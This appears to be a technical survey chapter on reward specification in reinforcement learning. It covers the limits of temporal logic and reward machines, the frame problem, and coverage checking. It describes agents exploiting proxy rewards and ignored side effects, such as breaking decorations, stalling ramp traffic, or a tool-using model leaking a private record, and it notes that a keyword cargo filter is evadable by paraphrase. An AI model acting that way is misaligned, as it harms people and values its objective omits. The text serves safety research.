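Whenever the left-hand side is true, the agent reaches the office, so the right-hand side is also true. The whole formula is equivalent to $\mathsf{F}\,o$, and breaking decorations never changes its truth value. A reader who searched the text for $*$ would wrongly conclude that the specification deals with decorations.

There is an exact check for this. Let $\varphi'$ be a copy of the formula $\varphi$ with a fresh proposition $*'$ in place of $*$. Then

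$$\varphi \wedge \neg\varphi'$$

is satisfiable exactly when two traces that differ only in $*$ get different verdicts. For the formula above it is unsatisfiable. Coverage checking automates a broader search for omissions of this kind.

Whether a proposition affects a formula's truth can also depend on the environment. The formula $\mathsf{G}((c \wedge o) \rightarrow \neg *)$ forbids breaking a decoration in any cell that has both coffee and an office mark. Over arbitrary traces, $*$ affects its truth. In the office, no cell has both marks, so the formula is true of every possible run and $*$ has no effect. To account for this, the designer can add $\mathsf{G}\,\neg(c \wedge o)$ to the check as an assumption.

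### When the vocabulary suffices but the logic does not

The labels may determine whether an effect occurs even when the chosen logic can't express it. The requirement "$p$ is true at every even step" uses only one proposition, yet no LTL formula expresses it. The formula $p \wedge \mathsf{G}(p \rightarrow \mathsf{XX}\,p)$, an obvious attempt, is too strict because if $p$ is true at step 1, it also requires $p$ at steps 3, 5 and so on.

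Let $t_k$ be the infinite trace in which $p$ is true at every step except step $k$. The requirement is true of $t_k$ when $k$ is odd and false when $k$ is even. But a formula with at most $n$ occurrences of "next" has the same truth value on every $t_k$ with $k > n$, so no such formula can express the requirement. The proof compares $t_{k+1}$ with $t_k$, using the fact that removing the first step of $t_{k+1}$ leaves $t_k$.

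- The proposition $p$ is true at step 0 of both traces, and "not" and "and" depend only on smaller formulas.
- $\mathsf{X}\psi$ is true of $t_{k+1}$ if $\psi$ is true of $t_k$, and true of $t_k$ if $\psi$ is true of $t_{k-1}$. Since $\psi$ has one "next" fewer, it has the same truth value on both.
- For $\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\beta$, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same truth value on $t_{k+1}$ as on $t_k$, by the induction hypothesis. If $\beta$ is true, the "until" is true of both. If $\beta$ is false, the "until" is true of $t_{k+1}$ when $\alpha$ is true there and $\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\beta$ is true of $t_k$. With $\beta$ false, the second condition already implies that $\alpha$ is true, so the "until" is true of both traces or of neither.

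A finite automaton can check that $p$ holds at every even step with only two working states, one for even steps and one for odd. It alternates between them and rejects the trace if $p$ is false at an even step. A handwritten reward machine can therefore enforce this requirement with the same vocabulary, although no machine compiled from an LTL formula can.

Finite automata also cannot express some requirements, such as "the agent visits A and B equally often". An automaton would need a different state for each possible number of visits to A. Because it has finitely many states, two different numbers must lead to the same state. The automaton then gives the same verdict for both after any later visits to B, even though those visits can match only one of the numbers. Toro Icarte and colleagues state this limit for reward machines, with counting visits as their example, and say that overcoming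 it would require an external memory. If no episode lasts more than $T$ steps, though, the difference between the two counts is always between $-T$ and $T$, so $2T + 1$ states are enough to track it.

Kekatos and colleagues prove a similar limit for a much richer language, metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which adds time limits and phrases such as "for every record" to temporal logic. In their example, medical records can travel through a network's open channels, and no record with a casualty's details may be in a forbidden part of the network or be able to get there. The formula can refer to every channel open at the current moment, so the vocabulary isn't the obstacle. But no single MFOTL formula expresses the requirement correctly for networks of every size. A formula can express that a forbidden location is at most three channels away, or at most ten, but first-order logic cannot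 express "any number of channels away". The temporal operators don't help because they range over moments in time, not over channels.

The limit doesn't apply to a known network, because a formula can list all its paths. Kekatos and colleagues therefore say that the theorem has little practical force by itself, and they put more weight on the fact that channels open while the agent is working. When a channel opens, a formula that lists the original paths becomes out of date, but one written for a fixed maximum number of locations does not. The theorem also doesn't cover logics with recursion, which can express the requirement. In Kekatos and colleagues' own system, a separate program finds the paths, which moves the difficult step from the logic to the procedure that produces the facts.

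In a simpler case from their experiments, an urgent casualty must be evacuated within an hour. In 18 test runs of the evacuation agent, their own monitor found six moments when the agent violated a temporal rule. MonPoly, a tool that supports time limits, found the same six. DejaVu, which they could give only an untimed version of the rules, found five. It missed the moment when the agent had all the clearances but launched too late, because the untimed rules couldn't refer to the events' timestamps.

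A designer can close these gaps without a new sensor, either by switching to a stronger formalism or by computing the hard part separately and supplying the result as a proposition. For the second option, a labelling function $L(s, a, s')$ has no memory, so a proposition for "A and B have had equally many visits" requires an environment state that includes the counts.

### Labels that stand in for other events

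Whether an effect is inexpressible depends on the environment as well as the vocabulary, because the test compares possible runs. Suppose the vocabulary lacks $*$ and the office's only decoration is on the cell marked A. Then a run breaks the decoration exactly when $A$ appears in one of its labels, so the formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg A$ forbids breaking it even though the formula doesn't mention decorations.

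If someone moves the decoration to the unmarked cell (3, 5), the same formula allows the agent to break it and forbids harmless visits to A. The vocabulary and labelling function are also unchanged, but they can no longer express the breakage.

Software engineers have long distinguished the facts they care about from the facts a program can access. In Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, a requirement is a desired relationship among facts about the environment, while a specification may mention only the facts that the environment shares with the machine. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the link between them as

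$$\{\mathit{SPEC}, \mathit{ASM}, \mathit{DOM}\} \models \mathit{Req}.$$

If the machine satisfies the specification, and the assumptions and known properties of the surrounding world are true, the requirement is met. In the office, $\mathsf{G}\,\neg A$ is the specification, "never break the decoration" is the requirement, and "the decoration is on A" is the assumption that connects them.

His example is an automatic handbrake. The brake should release when the driver wants to start, but the controller can't detect what the driver wants. It uses the motor's speed instead, assuming that the speed rises exactly when the driver presses the accelerator. Air conditioning also raises the motor's speed, so on a hot day the brake could release when no one is trying to drive off. The designer could add the state of the air conditioning to the condition for releasing the brake, or give the driver a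 button. Either change adds a fact that distinguishes two situations that had the same label.

A 1993 landing at Warsaw shows how serious such a failure can be. An Airbus A320 landed in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* reports that two people died. Some of the braking systems are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft enabled them only when its sensors indicated that it was on the ground. According to an excerpt of the accident report published by the University of Bielefeld, the right landing gear touched down 770 metres from the start of the runway and the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The compression of the shock absorbers unlocked the ground spoilers and reverse thrust only after the left gear touched down. The wheel brakes depended on the rotation of the wheels.

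Van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers may have implicitly assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. This is false when tyres slide on a film of water. The accident report's details about the shock absorbers suggest that the wheels were only part of the problem. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, says that the inquiry found no error in the control system, which had worked as specified.

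These sources don't show which kind of gap it was. If the computer had a separate reading for the right shock absorber, it had information about the first touchdown that the rule didn't use. If it had only a combined signal for both shock absorbers, the vocabulary was too coarse to express the first touchdown.

Ladkin recommends giving each condition in the environment and its sensed value separate names, such as "in flight" and "sensed in flight". This makes it possible to ask when the two values could differ. He lists 30 variables from the flight manual's description of the braking systems, eight of which represent conditions in the environment.

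A stand-in may also work on every run so far and fail on one that nobody has seen. The definition includes runs that no policy has yet produced, so recorded runs can prove that an effect is inexpressible, but not that the labels always determine whether it occurred.

### Can careful specification close the gap?

One natural response is that these are all failures of care. A sufficiently thorough designer could avoid them, on the following argument:

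1. The designer can list every relevant effect in advance.
2. The designer can ground each effect on the list, so that its proposition is true exactly when the effect occurs.
3. A final clause, "nothing else changes", covers whatever the list leaves out.
4. Therefore, a careful specification leaves no relevant effect unchecked.

If the first two premises are true, the third is unnecessary. It is there in case the list is incomplete.

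The first premise requires the designer to know where to look. Van Lamsweerde points out that a handbrake's designer has to consider air conditioning, even though the two seem unrelated. For security the boundary is even less clear, and he asks whether a handbrake specification should cover a thief who releases the brake. He describes a systematic method for questioning an assumption by negating it and working backwards through known facts about the world to find what could make the negation true. The method can find surprising combinations of known facts, but it won't find a cause that those facts don't include.

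Kekatos and colleagues had the much smaller task of finding every tool that could put a record somewhere. They at first missed three, so the agent could create a record, copy one or derive a summary from one without triggering the rule about forbidden locations. They found each of the three by a different accident, one of them when a live agent took the steps in an unexpected order.

The second premise is hard to satisfy even for effects that everyone has thought of. In the A320, "the plane is on the ground" was obvious to include, but its grounding failed in a storm. Some facts may have no adequate grounding. In the evacuation example, displaying a medical marking while carrying ammunition can amount to the war crime of perfidy, but only with a certain intent. Kekatos and colleagues say that a monitor can't establish intent, so their rule blocks the flight based on the observable facts alone.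 Their system detects ammunition by searching the written cargo description for words from a fixed list, and they note that an attacker could get past it by paraphrasing.

A badly grounded proposition can also make a specification worse. In the office example of Verginis and colleagues, the agent's mistaken map puts an obstacle on the coffee cell. A successful delivery is then labeled with an obstacle, so the correct machine gives it no reward.

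### The scope of "nothing else changes"

The third premise has long been a standard answer to the frame problem in artificial intelligence. A program that reasons about actions needs a way to determine what each action leaves unchanged. The early solution was to write a separate axiom for each pair of an action and a fact, which can take 200 axioms for ten actions and twenty facts. In John McCarthy's notes, preserved in the SAILDART archive (1980), one such axiom is that moving a block doesn't change the colour of anything.

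In 1980, Reiter proposed a general rule of assuming that a fact persists unless there is reason to think otherwise. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the proposal remained "untested and suspect" for years, until advances in logic programming and satisfiability solvers made it a basis for important applications. In *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) addressed the same problem for software, where a description of what a procedure changes must also convey what it leaves unchanged.

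A rule like Reiter's describes how the world behaves, whereas premise 3 needs a prohibition. In temporal logic, the designer can choose a set $Q \subseteq P$ of propositions that the task may change and require all the others to stay constant:

$$\bigwedge_{p\, \in\, P \setminus Q} \mathsf{G}\big((p \rightarrow \neg\mathsf{X}\neg p) \wedge (\neg p \rightarrow \neg\mathsf{X}\,p)\big).$$

The formula means that if $p$ is true it isn't false at the next step, and if it is false it isn't true at the next step. (The double negatives make both conditions hold automatically at the last step of a finite trace.)

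The large conjunction ranges over members of $P$. Without $*$, the office vocabulary has seven propositions. If the task may change $c$ and $o$, the clause covers the other five, which are the mail and A to D. None of the five is ever true on the careful or the careless run, so both runs satisfy the clause. "Nothing else changes" means only that none of these five changes. The axiom about the colour of blocks has the same limit, since it exists because the language has a word for colour and implies nothing about the blocks' temperature.

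The clause strongly guards against omitted effects because it constrains every proposition outside $Q$, including those the designer never thought about in connection with the task. However, it also forbids harmless changes, such as walking across A on the shortest route, until someone adds them to $Q$. It does not constrain effects that the vocabulary cannot express.

A defender of the argument could use the raw state instead. In a simulator, a program can compare all the state variables before and after each step and set a proposition called "unexpected change" to true if any variable outside an approved list differs. This single proposition covers effects that nobody listed, but only if they change a variable in the simulator's state. If the state is just the agent's position, as in the original coffee example, the comparison misses a broken decoration because no variable represents it.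 A physical office has no complete list of variables to compare. It also has people who move chairs and water plants, so the program would have to distinguish the agent's changes from everyone else's.

### Closed environments

For a small, fixed environment with a finite model, a designer can always choose a vocabulary that can express everything the model represents. The office has 108 cells, so seven propositions are enough to give each cell a different label ($2^7 = 128$). Two more can record which of the four moves the agent made. The label trace then identifies the entire raw run, and therefore determines every fact about the run that the model can represent.

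Such a vocabulary works for only one floor plan, which gives up the main advantage of abstract specifications. But a designer rarely needs to identify every cell, because the vocabulary only has to separate runs that differ in a relevant effect. In the example with one decoration, adding $*$ is enough, and the search through pairs of states can confirm this.

Because their environment is closed, Kekatos and colleagues could test all five tools that can place a record. Their test uses each tool to try to put a record in a forbidden location and checks that the monitor refuses. They also generated 400 random scenarios in each of two settings, varying details such as the distance to a threat and the timing of clearances. With the complete set of rules, the monitor missed no attacks and refused no legitimate actions. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends to 1.8%. All the scenarios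 came from seven families they had designed themselves, and they say the result shows robustness to changes in the details, not coverage of unknown attacks.

A finite vocabulary can therefore be sufficient for a particular environment, but a new tool or a redecorated office can make it insufficient. Van Lamsweerde recommends recording which specifications depend on which assumptions, so that engineers know what to revise when an assumption fails. For the formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg A$, they would record the assumption that the only decoration stands on A, and anyone who moves the decoration would need to know that the formula exists.

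## What optimisation does with effects the objective ignores

Both altered coffee machines give the same reward for a delivery whether or not a decoration breaks on the way. An agent trained on them still responds to everything else that affects its reward, so if going through a decoration saves time, the agent learns to take that route.

### Ties and near-ties

In the earlier comparison, the careful and careless routes both take four moves. If the rules ignore $*$, the routes tie, and the choice between them depends on details of the software, such as the order in which it lists the actions. An agent that chooses at random where the routes split breaks the decoration on half of its deliveries, while one that always takes the first listed action breaks it either every time or never.

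Now suppose that a delivery takes 10 steps through a decoration or 14 steps around it. The agent receives a reward of 1 on the last step, the discount factor is 0.9, and a reward on the first step would count in full. The two returns are

$$0.9^{9} \approx 0.387 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{13} \approx 0.254.$$

The agent strictly prefers the damaging route, because four extra steps would reduce its return by about a third. It gets more reward for arriving early, and breaks the decoration only because it is in the way.

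A much weaker preference for speed leads to the same choice. With a discount factor of 0.999, the returns are 0.991 and 0.987, and an exact optimizer still takes the shorter route. Without discounting, both routes return 1, but a penalty of 0.01 per step reduces the returns to 0.90 and 0.86. If episodes end after 12 steps, the careful route earns nothing.

A penalty for breakage has to outweigh the difference of 0.133. If the decoration breaks on step 5, discounting multiplies the penalty by $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, so the penalty must be more than about 0.20. Under the earlier test, a specification with a penalty of 0.1 constrains the breakage, but the best policy still breaks the decoration.

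An optimising agent leaves some things alone even though its objective ignores them. A decoration in a far corner survives because walking over to it would waste steps. The agent brings about the ignored effects that raise its return, though a real learning agent may miss some of these because it estimates returns from noisy experience and may never try a shorter route.

### Objectives about one aspect of the world

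*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the general form of this argument. Its example is a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase.

An objective about one aspect of an environment gives equal value to any two outcomes that match on that aspect, however much they differ in other ways. In a large environment they can differ greatly, so an agent may cause major disruption to gain "even a tiny advantage" on its task. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and listing every such possibility may not be feasible.

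Amodei and colleagues add that side effects are likely to be negative on average, because the environment may already reflect what people want. That premise is more plausible for a tidy office than for a derelict one. The argument does not need it when the agent's shortcut leads through something valuable, as in the 10-step delivery.

### When the ignored attributes run down

How large can the loss be? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain assumptions it has no limit.

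In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Human utility $U$ increases with every attribute. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute, so at the boundary more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum $b_i$. The robot's objective increases with each of $J < L$ attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot keeps changing the world until the objective approaches its highest possible value.

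Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could do better by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

This needn't be bad overall, so the second theorem concerns total utility. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \leq 0$ and $U(s) \geq u$ is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any $u$, however low, the robot ends up with utility of at most $u$, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds: without compactness, this guarantee fails for some objective.

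Their example is a system that recommends content. The attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the objective still rewards further shifts. If no attribute can go below zero, the system finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, the others at 0, and a total of 14.1. The early results looked like success. (With a minimum of zero, the loss here is limited. The theorem's unlimited loss requires an attribute that can fall much further.)

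The coffee task violates several of the assumptions:

- An office with one decoration can lose only one decoration, so the loss has a limit.
- A decoration in a corner doesn't compete with the delivery for anything, so the agent gains nothing by destroying it.
- The delivery reward can't increase further once the agent has found the shortest route.

Compactness can also fail when trade-offs never get worse. If utility is $s_1 + s_2$ and the constraint is $s_1 + s_2 \leq 10$, a robot that maximises only $s_1$ can trade $s_2$ for $s_1$ forever without reducing total utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition for compactness that includes diminishing returns, meaning that as an attribute increases, each further unit adds less utility relative to the resources it uses.

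They also prove that each gain in the objective is a real gain if the robot keeps every ignored attribute constant and its objective is true utility with those attributes fixed. This is the "nothing else changes" clause again, applied to everything people value instead of to the vocabulary. They acknowledge that it is hard to require a robot to leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone. Another remedy is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals. That guarantees improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, moves slowly enough, and always has an objective made up of the attributes that currently matter most.

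In a recent successor, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study information instead of competing attributes. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy for the designer's true reward, where both rewards depend only on outcomes. They measure how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. A fixed-length message from the designer needs at least that many bits.

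Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. One is the value of a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as that of a robot with random, untrained settings, which falls over and lies there. The other is the value when an expert agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two. They argue that under their conditions, a capable agent with a fixed objective tends towards catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results.

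The setting assumes that most outcomes are worth almost nothing and that an ignorant agent leaves the world in a state worth much more. Amodei and colleagues start from a similar premise about the existing state of the environment. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that can rearrange an energy grid than for one that can only walk around an office.

### Proxy rewards and more capable agents

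If an agent has to find a shortcut before it can exploit it, stronger agents should do more damage. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by training agents on a proxy reward and then scoring them on a true reward that the agents never received. They distinguish three kinds of proxy error:

- **Misweighting.** The proxy includes the right things but gives one too little weight.
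- **Ontological.** The proxy uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- **Scope.** The proxy measures the right thing in only some places or at some times, such as traffic speed on highways but not on local streets.

A misweighted reward is like the penalty of 0.1 above, because it includes the effect but gives it too little weight. A scope error is closer to a gap in the labelling function, because whatever happens outside the measured area can't affect the reward.

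"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tests nine proxy rewards in four simulators: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, restrictions during a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. It varies the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
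|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost weighted too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
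| Riverraid | Smooth movement weighted too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In the traffic simulator, cars from a ramp merge onto a highway. When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped those cars on the ramp. Highway traffic moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the wait on the ramp made the average commute much longer.

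The COVID proxy that omits political cost is the closest equivalent to the ignored decoration. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before visible signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. Pan and colleagues judged this policy politically costly because the public would face strict rules for no apparent reason.

The proxies were not obviously bad, since in most cases the proxy and true rewards were strongly positively correlated across an agent's runs. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. The sudden changes are also a problem for testing, because a designer who tests small agents may see no sign of what a larger one will do.

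More capability didn't always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better as their networks grew, and their true reward rose too. But the count of five harmful proxies out of nine covers only the effect of network size. Longer training on the Riverraid proxy for smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists that proxy as harmless.

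### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent could allow for its designer having forgotten something. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about the true reward rather than its definition. In their example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava.

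Let $\phi(\xi)$ list how much of each feature occurs on a run $\xi$, and let a reward be a set of weights on those features. If the true weights are $w^*$, the probability that Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big),$$

where the expectation is over the runs that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns her written weights into probabilities for the true ones.

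The training maps contain no lava, so a lava weight of 0 and one of −100 lead to the same behaviour on them. Alice's reward therefore provides no evidence about which weight she would want. The robot samples many plausible sets of weights and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across them, so it goes around the lava.

The experiments cover gaps similar to both of those in the coffee machines. In the simpler version, the robot had a feature for lava that Alice's reward didn't include. In the harder version, it had no such feature and instead received 50 numbers for each cell, with a different distribution for each terrain. When Alice's reward used those raw numbers, the robot still avoided most of the lava. When a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier works like a labelling function with no proposition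 for lava. If it labels a lava cell as a target, any reward computed from its output is the same for that cell as for a real target.

This caution applies to everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if none had appeared in training.

### Penalties that don't name the effect

Other methods penalize the agent for changing what it could do later, so the designer doesn't have to list the changes. One is attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, subtract $\lambda\, d(s,a)$ from the task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, where

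$$d(s,a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

The designer supplies $n$ auxiliary rewards, which may be random. $q_i(s,a)$ is the best discounted return the agent could get from the $i$-th reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large when an action greatly changes how well the agent could do on the auxiliary rewards.

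In the 10-step delivery, a penalty on step 5 had to exceed about 0.20. If breaking the decoration changes the auxiliary values by 0.5 on average, and if we ignore the smaller penalties for ordinary moves, $\lambda$ must exceed about 0.41.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a grid. The agent earned its task reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. The side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed green cells, which had no effect on the task reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

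| Task | Task reward | Side effects (% of those without AUP) |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Higher | 28 |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | Lower | 63 |
| Create grey cells, while yellow cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39 |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75 |

A single auxiliary reward was enough to reduce side effects. It was the output of a network that had learned, from random exploration, to compress the agent's view into one number, and it didn't refer to green cells. An agent with a simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, caused even fewer side effects in two of the tasks without random growth, but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

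If $\lambda$ is too large, the safest choice is to do nothing. In one set of tests, the agent became more cautious as $\lambda$ rose and eventually stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) reports a more extreme case in which training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead give the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could do other tasks. The basic bonus in state $s_T$ is

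$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}\big].$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state. $F(i)$ is the probability of the task, $N_i(s_T)$ is the number of steps the task would take, and $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. $D(s_T)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. An agent that breaks a vase loses the part of the bonus that comes from goal states in which the vase is intact.

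A simpler bonus rewards only the ability to return to the starting state, but it stops working when the task itself is irreversible. An agent making an omelette loses the bonus once it breaks an egg, and then has no further reason to avoid other irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

Krakovna and colleagues compared these bonuses in small gridworlds. In Vase, as in the 10-step delivery, the shortest path goes through something breakable. In Box, the agent has to push a box aside and can leave it movable or trap it in a corner. In Coins, the agent collects two coins and may trap two boxes on the way. The numbers are side effects per episode, except in Sushi, where they are counts of interference with someone else's food.

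| Bonus | Vase | Box | Coins | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Return to start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Future tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results come from agents that computed the bonus exactly. A neural-network approximation, which is more practical in larger environments, was less reliable, averaging 0.12 side effects in Vase, 0.22 in Box and 0.53 in Coins.

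### Dependence on the agent's state

AUP and the future-task bonus depend on the agent's states and actions, not on labels, so they can distinguish two runs with the same label trace, as a general reward machine can. A designer whose vocabulary lacks $*$ could use either to discourage breakage without adding a proposition.

The AUP penalty and the future-task bonus can discourage breaking a decoration only if the state records the breakage. If the state contains only the agent's position, breaking a decoration affects neither. Adding a "decoration broken" flag fixes this for the future-task bonus, because half of the goal states then require an intact decoration. AUP also needs an auxiliary reward whose attainable value changes with the flag.

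Amodei and colleagues foresaw a related difficulty for methods that measure the distance between states. A spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the state is represented. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, likewise describes two early proposals as probably sensitive to the choice of state variables and distance measure. In SafeLife, the agent saw only the 25 by 25 cells around itself, and Turner and colleagues note that the auxiliary values might not reflect more distant effects.

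### Dependence on a baseline

In the Sushi environment, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can't reach any future goal that involves the dish. The basic future-task bonus therefore gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state $s_T$ with the state $s'_T$ that would have resulted from a default policy, such as doing nothing. They replace the expectation in the bonus with

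$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}\big].$$

A task that would have become impossible anyway now contributes nothing, whatever the agent does. In deterministic environments, this provably removes the incentive to interfere.

Someone still has to choose the default. Doing nothing can cause harm, as in Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot carrying a heavy box. The starting point of the comparison matters too. Suppose the agent opens a door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from the previous state. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent receives no penalty for walking away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the default policy from the beginning of the episode, when the door is still shut and the vase is safe.

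Later papers use different baselines and penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline so that inaction has no penalty and the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one action. It penalizes only negative changes in the estimated values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a version of AUP with a designated baseline action and penalizes changes in either direction, which helps avoid giving the agent a reason to protect particular abilities. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is the outcome minus a multiple of the harm rate relative to a reference action. The harm rate of an operation can therefore depend on whether the reference is a milder treatment or no treatment.

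*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the different objection that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, which may not coincide with other people's. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites earlier research on side effects and reversibility as background for its work on language models that call software tools. Such a model could send a private record to an outsider, keep its own copy, and still be able to do nearly everything it could do before. Unless the model's state includes what the outsider knows, the penalty for the disclosure would be close to zero.

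## How to find what a specification leaves unchecked

If $*$ is in the vocabulary, the designer of the coffee task can repair the omission by adding one condition, $\mathsf{G}\,\neg *$, but first has to notice that it is missing. Ordinary verification gives little help with that, because most tools report success and stop if a model checker finds no violation in any of a system's possible runs. Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, pointed out that even this exhaustive search can miss a bug if it doesn't violate any of the properties, and proposed a measure of how complete a set of properties is.

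Software testers measure coverage by recording which parts of a program their tests execute. This measure would be useless for model checking, because a model checker visits every state. Hoskote and colleagues therefore needed a way to tell whether a state's contents affected the result.

### Flipping one proposition in one state

*Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, by Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, describes a measure that starts with a model that satisfies the specification. You flip the value of one proposition in one state, changing nothing else, and run the model checker again. The original value is covered if the specification now fails and uncovered if it still holds, because in that case the system could have had the opposite value there without violating the specification.

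A small model of the coffee run has four states in a line, $s_0$ to $s_3$, and $s_3$ repeats forever. The proposition $c$ is true only at $s_1$, $o$ only at $s_3$, and $*$ nowhere. With three propositions and four states, there are 12 possible flips. The table shows how each one affects $\mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o)$.

| Flipped proposition | At $s_0$ | At $s_1$ | At $s_2$ | At $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
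| $c$ | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| $o$ | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| $*$ | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Only two of the 12 flips break the specification, one by removing the only coffee and the other by removing the only office. The last row has no failures, so the formula would accept a broken decoration in any state. An omitted effect appears in a coverage check as a row without failures. Adding $\mathsf{G}\,\neg *$ turns all four entries in that row into failures, which brings the total to six.

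Each of the other six flips adds an extra coffee or office somewhere. The designer has to decide whether any of them is a gap. If the agent shouldn't enter the office before it has the coffee, the flip of $o$ at $s_0$ exposes a missing condition. If an early visit does no harm, the formula is fine.

Chockler and colleagues note that a conjunction leaves a flip uncovered exactly when each of its parts does. A designer can therefore add conditions one at a time and check only the new one. They also exclude propositions that the system can't control. Asking whether the specification covers "it is after noon" would make no sense, because the agent has to cope with both values.

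### When the proposition is missing

If $*$ is missing from $P$, there are only eight flips, and the same two break the specification. A reader could not tell from the result that decorations exist. The covered share rises from 2 of 12 (17%) to 2 of 8 (25%), so a designer could raise the score by deleting the proposition.

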